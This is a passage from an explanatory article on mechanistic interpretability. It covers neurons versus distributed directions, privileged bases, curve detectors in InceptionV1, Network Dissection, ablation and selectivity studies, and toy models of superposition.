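# The physical basis of learned concepts in neural networks: neurons, attention heads, circuits and gradients

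## What it would mean for a concept to have a physical basis

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples. A trained network behaves as if it had concepts. An image classifier separates dogs from cars. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, writes "are" after "the keys" and "is" after "the key", even in sentences that were not in its training data. No programmer wrote a rule for plurals or designed a part of the network to hold one. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of networks, partly to find out which parts represent such concepts.

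Suppose that two language models have the same design and receive the same words, "The keys to the cabinet". One reliably continues with "are"; the other gives "is" half of the time. The models must differ in their weights, but knowing this is not much use, because a large model has billions of weights, and the ones that matter for the plural presumably matter for other things too. For a better explanation, we would need to find a part or pattern small enough to examine, show that the first model uses it to get the verb right, and predict how changing it would affect the verb. "Physical basis" here refers only to the numbers in the network and their arrangement, regardless of which chips hold them.

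Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across different contexts. The word "bank" may refer to a lender or the edge of a river, depending on the sentence, but "financial institution" is the same concept wherever it appears. On this definition, a concept need not have a human name. The plural, for example, has one, which makes it convenient to study. A network may also use distinctions that nobody has named, and researchers have done much less to find those.

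### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one entry in the output list. To compute it, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. A concept could therefore correspond to a single axis, with one neuron's activation rising for plural nouns, or to a direction that mixes several neurons, none of which cleanly separates singular from plural by itself.

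Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. Its layers do not replace this vector; they add to it. After two layers it is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself, each a is a contribution from attention and each m is a contribution from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. An MLP is a pair of weight matrices with a row of neurons in between, and it works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, through several heads that run in parallel. A head computes a score for each position that it may draw on, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds to the residual stream a mixture, in those proportions, of vectors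 that it has computed from those positions. In "The keys to the cabinet" the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. The information must therefore travel three words forward, to the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts what comes next, and only attention can carry it there.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation, made up of heads, neurons or other nodes and the connections along which one affects the next. Barez and colleagues note that researchers use the word in two kinds of work. Some look for a set of components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour over a whole dataset, while others trace what led to a single prediction.

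A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes with another. Suppose a neuron with activation a feeds an output y through a weight w, so that y = w × a. The gradient of y is w with respect to the activation and a with respect to the weight. If a = 3 and w = 2, these gradients are 2 and 3. If a = 0, the gradient with respect to the weight is zero, because changing the weight doesn't affect y on that input. Training computes gradients for the weights, uses them to update the weights and then discards them. Researchers can also compute gradients on a trained network. They have long done this with image classifiers to make saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

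These candidates are different kinds of things. An activation, whether of a neuron or along a direction, is a state that lasts only while the network processes an input. An attention head is an operation that the network applies to any text, and a circuit is a process that runs through several operations and states in order. The weights are a structure that remains when the network isn't running. A gradient exists only after someone chooses a quantity to differentiate and an input, then computes it.

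An experimenter can set a neuron to zero, or stop a head from writing to the residual stream, and see whether the verb changes. She cannot remove a gradient from a model that is producing text, because such a model does not use one. She can only use a gradient to choose which weights to change. Some accounts of a concept's physical basis are compatible. For example, a head could write a "plural" direction into the residual stream and a neuron could read it there, both because of their weights. But the claim that a layer codes the concept in a single neuron competes with the claim that the same layer codes it in a direction spread across several neurons.

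Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for states. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which may be a direction or something curved, whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. They caution that a model that declines harmful requests may have a direction that turns refusal up and down and still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found. Usage in the field varies. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call any subspace of the activations a feature and use experiments to determine whether it means anything.

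### One cell for each concept, or many

Neuroscientists had this argument before neural network researchers did. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each sensitive to one complex kind of thing, such as a face, a hand or a location. He expected them to be grouped in fields, and he predicted that a patient with damage to one field would lose the ability to recognise that category. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin of MIT, who did not know of Konorski's proposal, told his students a fictional story about a surgeon in the Urals who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in any view or likeness. The surgeon removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who then cannot remember his mother but still remembers the food she cooked. The surgeon goes on to study "grandmother cells", which became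 the common name for neurons this selective. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) retells the story and points out that many cells may respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two might have no noticeable effect.

Gross's own laboratory supplied some of the best early evidence in the early 1970s, when it reported neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys that fire selectively to hands and faces. Gross himself says that most such cells fail the strict definition, because even the most selective usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces. He took them for members of an ensemble. *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing*, a paper accepted for publication in 2016, found no reported case of a patient who had lost the recognition of a single, highly familiar object. This clinical evidence against grandmother cells is weaker than it looks, because if thousands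 of redundant cells stand for one grandmother, an injury would have to damage all of them and spare their neighbours to cause such a loss.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic statement of the opposing view. A local representation uses one computing unit for each entity, whereas a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many entities. When part of a stored pattern is activated, the connections between units activate the rest, and this is how the network recalls an item. Between recalls the pattern is not kept anywhere, since "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The network keeps only the connection strengths that can recreate it, and because each connection helps to store many patterns, no single memory has its own location.

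Such a scheme generalises automatically. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern overlaps with it, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training corrects the weights from the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the prediction comes to depend on the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. With one unit per animal, the designer would have to add a further mechanism to get this behaviour.

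Hinton and colleagues held that different modules handle different kinds of thing, and that a representation is spread across the units within a module rather than across the whole network. This makes the representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They also conceded that local and distributed codes are hard to separate cleanly. When a local unit partly activates its neighbours, many units are active for one concept, much as in a distributed code.

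If a network stores the plural in a local code, removing the right neuron, or the right few, ruins agreement but leaves its other language abilities intact, whereas with a distributed code, removing any one neuron slightly harms agreement and several unrelated abilities. Superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, may be an additional reason why concepts are spread across neurons in present-day networks.

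### When a single neuron can mean something

Whether a neuron is worth studying individually depends on whether the network treats its axis differently from other directions. For example, one neuron might output 1 for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one, while a second outputs 1 for a noun that names a person and 0 otherwise. "Keys" then gives (1, 0) and "girl" gives (0, 1). Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees turns "keys" into (0.71, 0.71) and "girl" into (−0.71, 0.71), so each coordinate now varies with both concepts.

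If the next layer only takes weighted sums, rotating its weights in the same way leaves the network's output unchanged. Before the rotation, the layer picked out the plural with the weights (1, 0), which now become (0.71, 0.71). The sum for "keys" is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, which is 1 up to rounding, and the sum for "girl" is 0, both as before. The plural has its own coordinate in only one of the two descriptions, but no test of the network's behaviour could favour either description.

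A ReLU in between changes this. Suppose the sums entering the two neurons are (1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the rotation comes first, the point becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result depends on where the axes lie because the ReLU acts on each axis separately, so the neuron axes form what researchers call a privileged basis.

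Transformers contain both cases. As Barez and colleagues explain, the hidden neurons of an MLP have a privileged basis, while in the residual stream no operation singles out the axes, so concepts may lie along any direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a formal version of the second case for an idealised residual network. Mixing the coordinates with a generic dense invertible matrix, and adjusting the weights to compensate, produces an equivalent network in which no coordinate matches any coordinate of the original.

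In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a working model. They first replaced the model's normalisation step with one that does not depend on the axes. Then they multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's error barely changed.

The coordinates of ordinary trained transformers do not look interchangeable. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should have been spread thinly over all the coordinates. The researchers ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and, with somewhat less certainty, rounding errors. They provisionally attributed the pattern to Adam, a widely used training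 algorithm that rescales the correction to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam could have this effect. If the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

Designers can change which directions a network's activations favour. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested new activation functions that privilege directions other than the neuron axes, and the activations clustered around those directions instead. Some of a neuron's apparent meaning may therefore come from the choice of activation function.

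de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much the axes matter in 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated unit of another and checked the match on sentences that they had held back. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. The pattern held when the targets were linguistic properties or recordings from human brains, where rotation lowered the correlation by about 17 per cent in one experiment and 27 per cent in another. In all these comparisons the models' own axes stayed well below the best rotation that the researchers could find. A coordinate taken at random from a language model is thus slightly more informative than an arbitrary direction, which is a poor basis for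 expecting to find "plural" sitting on one of them, though it does not rule out exceptions.

### Six tests

Six questions bear on any claim that a given unit carries a given concept.

1. Reading: can an observer tell from the unit whether the concept is present?
2. Selectivity: does the unit respond to nothing else?
3. Ablation: does the network lose the concept when an experimenter removes the unit, by setting it to zero or to an average value?
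4. Activation: does switching the unit on make the network behave as if the concept were present?
5. Compactness: is the description short? A list of ten thousand neurons might pass the ablation test and explain very little.
6. Agreement: would another method, or the same method on a retrained network, find the same unit?

Researchers often run the reading test with a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict, for example, whether a noun is singular or plural. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the information. Suppose two neurons both output 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and the next layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A probe on the second neuron would be right every time, but removing that neuron would not change the network's output.

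*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of this from brains and machines. Experimenters can decode an object's category from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language networks encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the property matters to the network's behaviour. A neuron's selectivity is also sometimes a poor predictor of its importance to the network's performance.

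Joshi and colleagues illustrate the same gap with refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a chatbot will refuse, one can read refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer produces it, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. Replacing the activations and seeing refusals change is stronger evidence, but only about the effect of that change on the prompts tested. It does not show that the experimenter has found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold against new attempts to get around it.

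Ablation can also mislead. If the next layer in the example instead added up both neurons, and the model wrote "are" whenever the total exceeded 0.5, both neurons would contribute to the verb. But removing either one would leave a total of 1, so the verb would change only if both were removed. Hu and colleagues report a similar effect in language models, where later parts of a network can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Ablation can also overstate a component's role. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch stops the singing at once because it disturbs circuits further along, whereas a permanent lesion of the same region causes only a temporary deficit. A researcher who saw only the silencing experiment would overestimate the region's role. This is one reason to pair ablation with the activation test and to check which other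 abilities suffer.

De Varda and colleagues distinguish between an axis recurring in independently trained systems and an axis matching a property that people have a name for, since either can happen without the other.

### One right answer, or the best one for a purpose

Suppose that four neurons, a direction and a pair of heads all pass most of the tests for "plural". A realist holds that one decomposition of the network is correct and that the rest are approximations to it or artifacts of the method. On this view, when two methods disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A pragmatist holds that the best unit depends on its intended use. Monitoring a concept requires a unit that passes the reading test, while deleting it requires one that passes the ablation test, and a pragmatist does not count it as an error if these are different units.

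The rotation example settles a small part of this. When rotating the residual stream and the weights together changes nothing, no fact about what the network computes could make one set of axes the right one. A realist about those axes could appeal only to traces left by the training algorithm. Realism about directions is easier to defend, because the rotation changes the coordinates of the "plural" direction but the next layer still responds to it.

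Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to test it against adjacent levels. Someone who has found a selective neuron should check whether the other neurons carry the information without it. In the prefrontal cortex they do, since experimenters can still decode the task after leaving out the selective cells. Someone who has found a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough. The right unit may vary from one phenomenon to the next, which is compatible with realism as long as nobody expects one kind of unit to serve for every concept.

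Joshi and colleagues lean the other way. They argue that evidence narrows the possible explanations to a class that fit equally well, and that identifiability is about what is "invariantly recoverable, not about what entities exist". They compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet tells them apart, so what one can discover depends on the interactions available. Because a method can succeed on its test prompts and fail elsewhere, they do not conclude that whatever works is good enough, and they want researchers to state when a success should carry over. A realist can still reply that one of the filings was magnetised before anybody tested it with a magnet.

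*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the programme of studying circuits, made three claims: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It called all three speculative and offered them under both readings, as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. It cited as a precedent three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

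The first claim is hard to refute because it has both an empirical and a normative version. If networks have no fundamental units, the empirical version fails, but the normative version holds as long as looking for features is useful. Olah and colleagues based their case on examples, mostly single neurons in an image network called InceptionV1, starting with a family of neurons that respond to curves.

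## Curve detectors in an image network: single neurons

InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. None of those categories is "curve", but some neurons in the network's early layers fire (take a positive activation) when a curved edge crosses their part of the image. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten of these neurons, all in a layer called 3b, and is probably the strongest evidence that single neurons can carry concepts.

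InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A "neuron" in such a network is one set of weights that produces a map of activations, with one entry per position. A curve detector can therefore respond to a curve anywhere in the image.

Cammarata and colleagues distinguish four claims about the ten neurons: that curves themselves make them fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they do not also detect something unrelated; and that together they cover every orientation.

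### What makes the neurons fire

Feature visualisation starts with an image and changes its pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons it produced pictures of curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. As Olah and colleagues point out, everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the link is causal. But the method only finds what activates a neuron most strongly, and a neuron that fires most strongly for curves could still respond weakly to something else.

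To check for this, the team tested one of the ten neurons, number 379, on photographs from ImageNet. It fired for 11 per cent of them. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. The images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves, but strong activations are so rare that most of the images he labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors, and argued that large activations matter more because they have a greater effect on the next layer. When they weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total.

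To explain the other 45 per cent, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into neuron 379, which gives its contribution to the sum, and turned the contributions into a picture. With these pictures, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This helps explain the remainder, but the team interpreted the pictures after proposing the curve hypothesis themselves, so 55 per cent is the safer figure.

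Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of their curves, so the team drew curves with known values, as neuroscientists do when they test cells in the visual system. The best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour and lighting made little difference. Drawings of angles were a harder test, because a neuron that only detects edges at the right slant should respond to those too. The curve neurons did respond when one arm of the angle lined up with part of their preferred curve, but they responded more when both arms roughly followed it, and more still as the researchers rounded off the corner. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could move an activation by several standard deviations.

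The team also rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron. As the photographs turned, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. The ten neurons cover most orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly fill these gaps.

### Reading the weights, and writing them by hand

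If we understand the neurons in one layer, we can read the weights into the next layer as a procedure. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. The weights from one simple curve detector to one full curve detector form a 5 × 5 grid, one for each position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore fires when short pieces of curve line up along an arc. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. The pattern rotates with the detector's orientation. The researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

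Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this interpretation in *Curve Circuits* by building artificial curve detectors, setting every weight by hand with no training. They showed drawn curves to both the artificial neurons and the originals. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations, although the artificial neurons handled colour and texture less well. Weights based on a wrong account of how the originals detect curves would have been unlikely to produce such similar responses.

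The evidence about how the rest of the network uses the curve neurons is weaker. Neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes take input from them, with weights that make sense for detecting those shapes. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call their evidence that features recur across networks anecdotal. None of their seven arguments that the curve detectors are genuine involves removing the neurons and counting the classifier's new mistakes. Of the six tests, the curve neurons do well on reading and selectivity, but the ablation test remains open.

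### Network Dissection and the rotation test

Ten neurons, chosen because they looked promising, are weak evidence about all the others. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had earlier devised a cruder test that could cover whole layers automatically. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron they found the threshold that only its top 0.5 per cent of activations exceed, enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, and kept the region above the threshold. They then compared this region with the region marked for each concept, over all the images:

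score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

A neuron counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low: if the two regions are equally large, an overlap of about 8 per cent is enough. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. They also asked people to judge the labels. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, the judges accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of descriptions written by humans. For the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent.

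Bau and colleagues used the method to test directly whether the neuron axes matter. They took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, and applied a random rotation to the activations of its last convolutional layer. This replaced the layer's 256 neurons with 256 new coordinates, each a mixture of the old ones. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a coordinate fell by 80 per cent, and by less when the rotation was smaller.

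A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number fell in both. To test whether a network could also learn from the rotated layer, the researchers froze the lower layers of a scene classifier that was 50.3 per cent accurate and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original coordinates and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

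The large drop in matches after rotation means that training had put concepts on or near the neuron axes far more often than chance would, as one would expect where a ReLU gives the axes a special role. Earlier researchers had claimed roughly that concepts lie in all directions alike, so that almost any mixture of neurons would match something on the list. If so, rotating the layer would have changed which concepts were matched, but not how many. The retraining result means that the classifier does not need concepts to line up with neurons to be accurate.

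Random mixtures are a weak comparison, though, because nearly all of them blend many neurons. If the best match for "lamp" were a mixture of three neurons, it would not show up in either the original coordinates or the rotated ones. The alignment also depends on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations during training, left accuracy almost unchanged (50.5 per cent, against about 50.0) but markedly reduced the number of concepts with a matching neuron.

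### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 also contains neurons that fit no single concept. Neuron 55 in a later layer, 4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this neuron produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Cammarata and colleagues could find nothing that these have in common, and they call such neurons polysemantic. Some neurons that seem to mix concepts instead respond to a single unfamiliar one. In layer 4a, for instance, they found what seemed to be a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

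Network Dissection tends to hide neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because it gives each neuron only its top-ranked label. In a network of the same design trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues found one neuron that fired for horses and dogs and another that fired for white ellipsoids and jets. The method would still count each of them as a detector for one concept.

Polysemantic neurons make the weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts. Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to remove one concept without affecting others. Zeroing neuron 55 to get rid of cars would also remove part of the network's information about cats.

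In layer 4c, the network has a neuron for cars alone, which fires when windows appear above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They suggested that this lets the network use fewer neurons. Later work on superposition tested the idea in small constructed networks.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret are also the ones a classifier depends on. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. For each neuron they computed a selectivity index:

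selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the average activation for the class that excites the neuron most and m₂ is the average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. One that fires only for cats scores 1, and one that fires equally for all classes scores 0. The researchers then set each neuron to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

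The correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing a selective neuron tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Selective neurons were also no more important than others in the ImageNet network. A separate experiment supported these results. As the researchers removed more neurons, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned the true ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying networks through them might be misleading.

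They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. Curves occur in clocks, cups and wheels, so a perfect curve detector could score close to zero on the index. The study's evidence against looking for a class such as "cat" in a single neuron therefore doesn't apply to a feature such as "curve".

The main reply came from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that removing one neuron barely affects overall accuracy, then looked at each class separately. In a scene classifier with 365 classes, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent. Such losses barely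 change an average over 365 classes. If one class loses 23 points and the rest lose none, the average falls by 0.06 points.

The worst-hit of 365 classes will always lose some accuracy, even by chance, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the measurement after a random rotation. Removing a neuron did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. Removing a more selective neuron also did more damage to its worst-hit class, though less to overall accuracy. The two studies are compatible, but the second study's per-class measurement is more useful for locating a concept, because a neuron for beds should matter for recognizing bedrooms but not necessarily coastlines.

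Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation overlooks neurons that have backups and shows only whether a trained network relies on a neuron, not whether the network had to learn it. So they added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. A network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet became over 2 per cent more accurate. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. They also checked that the penalty had not just moved the selectivity from the neuron axes to other directions.

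A network can therefore classify well with almost no class-selective neurons. Ordinary networks may still use the ones they develop, and the bedroom result is evidence that they do. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that these neurons matter for learning during the first passes through the training data, which may be why they appear even if a finished network could work without them.

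### If neurons were the basis

If each concept had its own neuron, a researcher could list what a layer represents by going through its neurons one at a time. AlexNet's last convolutional layer could then represent at most 256 concepts. The researcher could check whether a concept was active on a given image by reading its neuron's activation, and could stop a classifier from using the concept by setting that activation to zero.

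Even in the favourable cases, a concept does not correspond to a single neuron. Ten neurons in layer 3b detect curves, and three neighbouring layers contain more curve detectors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given scene class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 per cent on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. Removing random neurons had a negligible effect. A bedroom contains beds, lamps and windows, so needing ten neurons to recognise one is compatible with having one neuron for each part. But removing the bed neuron alone lowered accuracy on bedrooms by only 15 per cent, so either other neurons also represent beds or the classifier can use other cues.

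InceptionV1 was already about five years old when Cammarata and colleagues studied it, and AlexNet is older. Later work on InceptionV1 has moved away from treating neurons as the natural unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. The paper found curve detectors at orientations in the gaps between those of the known curve neurons. These detectors respond to drawn curves much as the neurons do, but each is a direction that can combine several neurons, so a search of single neurons would have missed them.

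## Superposition in small constructed networks: more concepts than neurons

Nobody has a full list of the concepts InceptionV1 represents, so nobody can tell whether it saves neurons by using the same ones for cats and cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by building tiny networks and choosing the concepts themselves. They wanted to test whether training ever produces superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The idea had come up some years earlier in studies of word embeddings (the vectors that represent words), as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) recounts, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a neural network.

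### The toy model

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The researchers set the probability that a feature is off, which they call its sparsity. A feature that is on takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden layer h of only m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden layer. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds an adjustable offset from the list b, and applies the ReLU. The entries of WᵀW are therefore the dot products between pairs of directions. Where two directions are orthogonal the entry is zero, and neither feature disturbs the reading of the other. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

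loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i. A network that tells dog breeds apart gains a lot from detecting floppy ears and little from detecting waterfalls, and the weights Iᵢ imitate such differences.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When the features were on most of the time, it represented the two most important ones along orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with directions that formed a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU did not represent more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

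### Three features in two dimensions

An example small enough to work by hand shows why sparsity and the ReLU both matter. Three equally important features, each either 0 or 1, have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each direction has length 1, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The offsets are zero.

If only the first feature is on, WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. If the first two are on, WᵀWx is (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the network recovers half of each. If all three are on, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when all three are off. No decoder could tell those two inputs apart, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

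The triangle's average error depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is on with probability 0.01, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. At probability 0.5, they coincide on half of inputs. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever the third is on. At probability 0.01, the average squared error is 0.01 if the third feature is ignored and about 0.00015 with the triangle. At probability 0.5, the averages are 0.5 and 0.56, so the triangle is slightly worse.

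Without the ReLU, the two readings of −0.5 would remain, and a single active feature would cause an error of 0.5 (0.25 from each wrong reading). Over the three features, these errors add up to 1.5, which is more than the error of 1 from ignoring one feature. This holds however rare all the features are, so the linear version gains nothing from overlapping directions.

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is positive and the ReLU doesn't remove the interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when two neighbours are both on, the reading for each is 1.31 instead of 1. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks learned slightly negative offsets, which push small false readings below zero, and slightly longer directions, which make up for the strength that real readings lose.

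### Shares of a dimension

If features share dimensions, one can ask how much of a dimension each of them gets. Elhage and colleagues define the share of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, Ŵᵢ is that direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature that is orthogonal to all others has a share of 1. In the triangle each share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available.

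The researchers then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The shares clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
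| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several such shapes fit into one layer in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. One arrangement can change abruptly into another. Making one of the five features in a pentagon rarer stretched the pentagon. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution became two opposite pairs, and the fifth feature was no longer represented. Features that always occurred together tended to take orthogonal directions, because interference between them would do the most harm, while features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

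Elhage and colleagues suspected that the polygons were partly peculiar to their toy model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that a model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small polygons. They also report that correlated data can produce clusters and rings. There is therefore little reason to expect pentagons in a language model.

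### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

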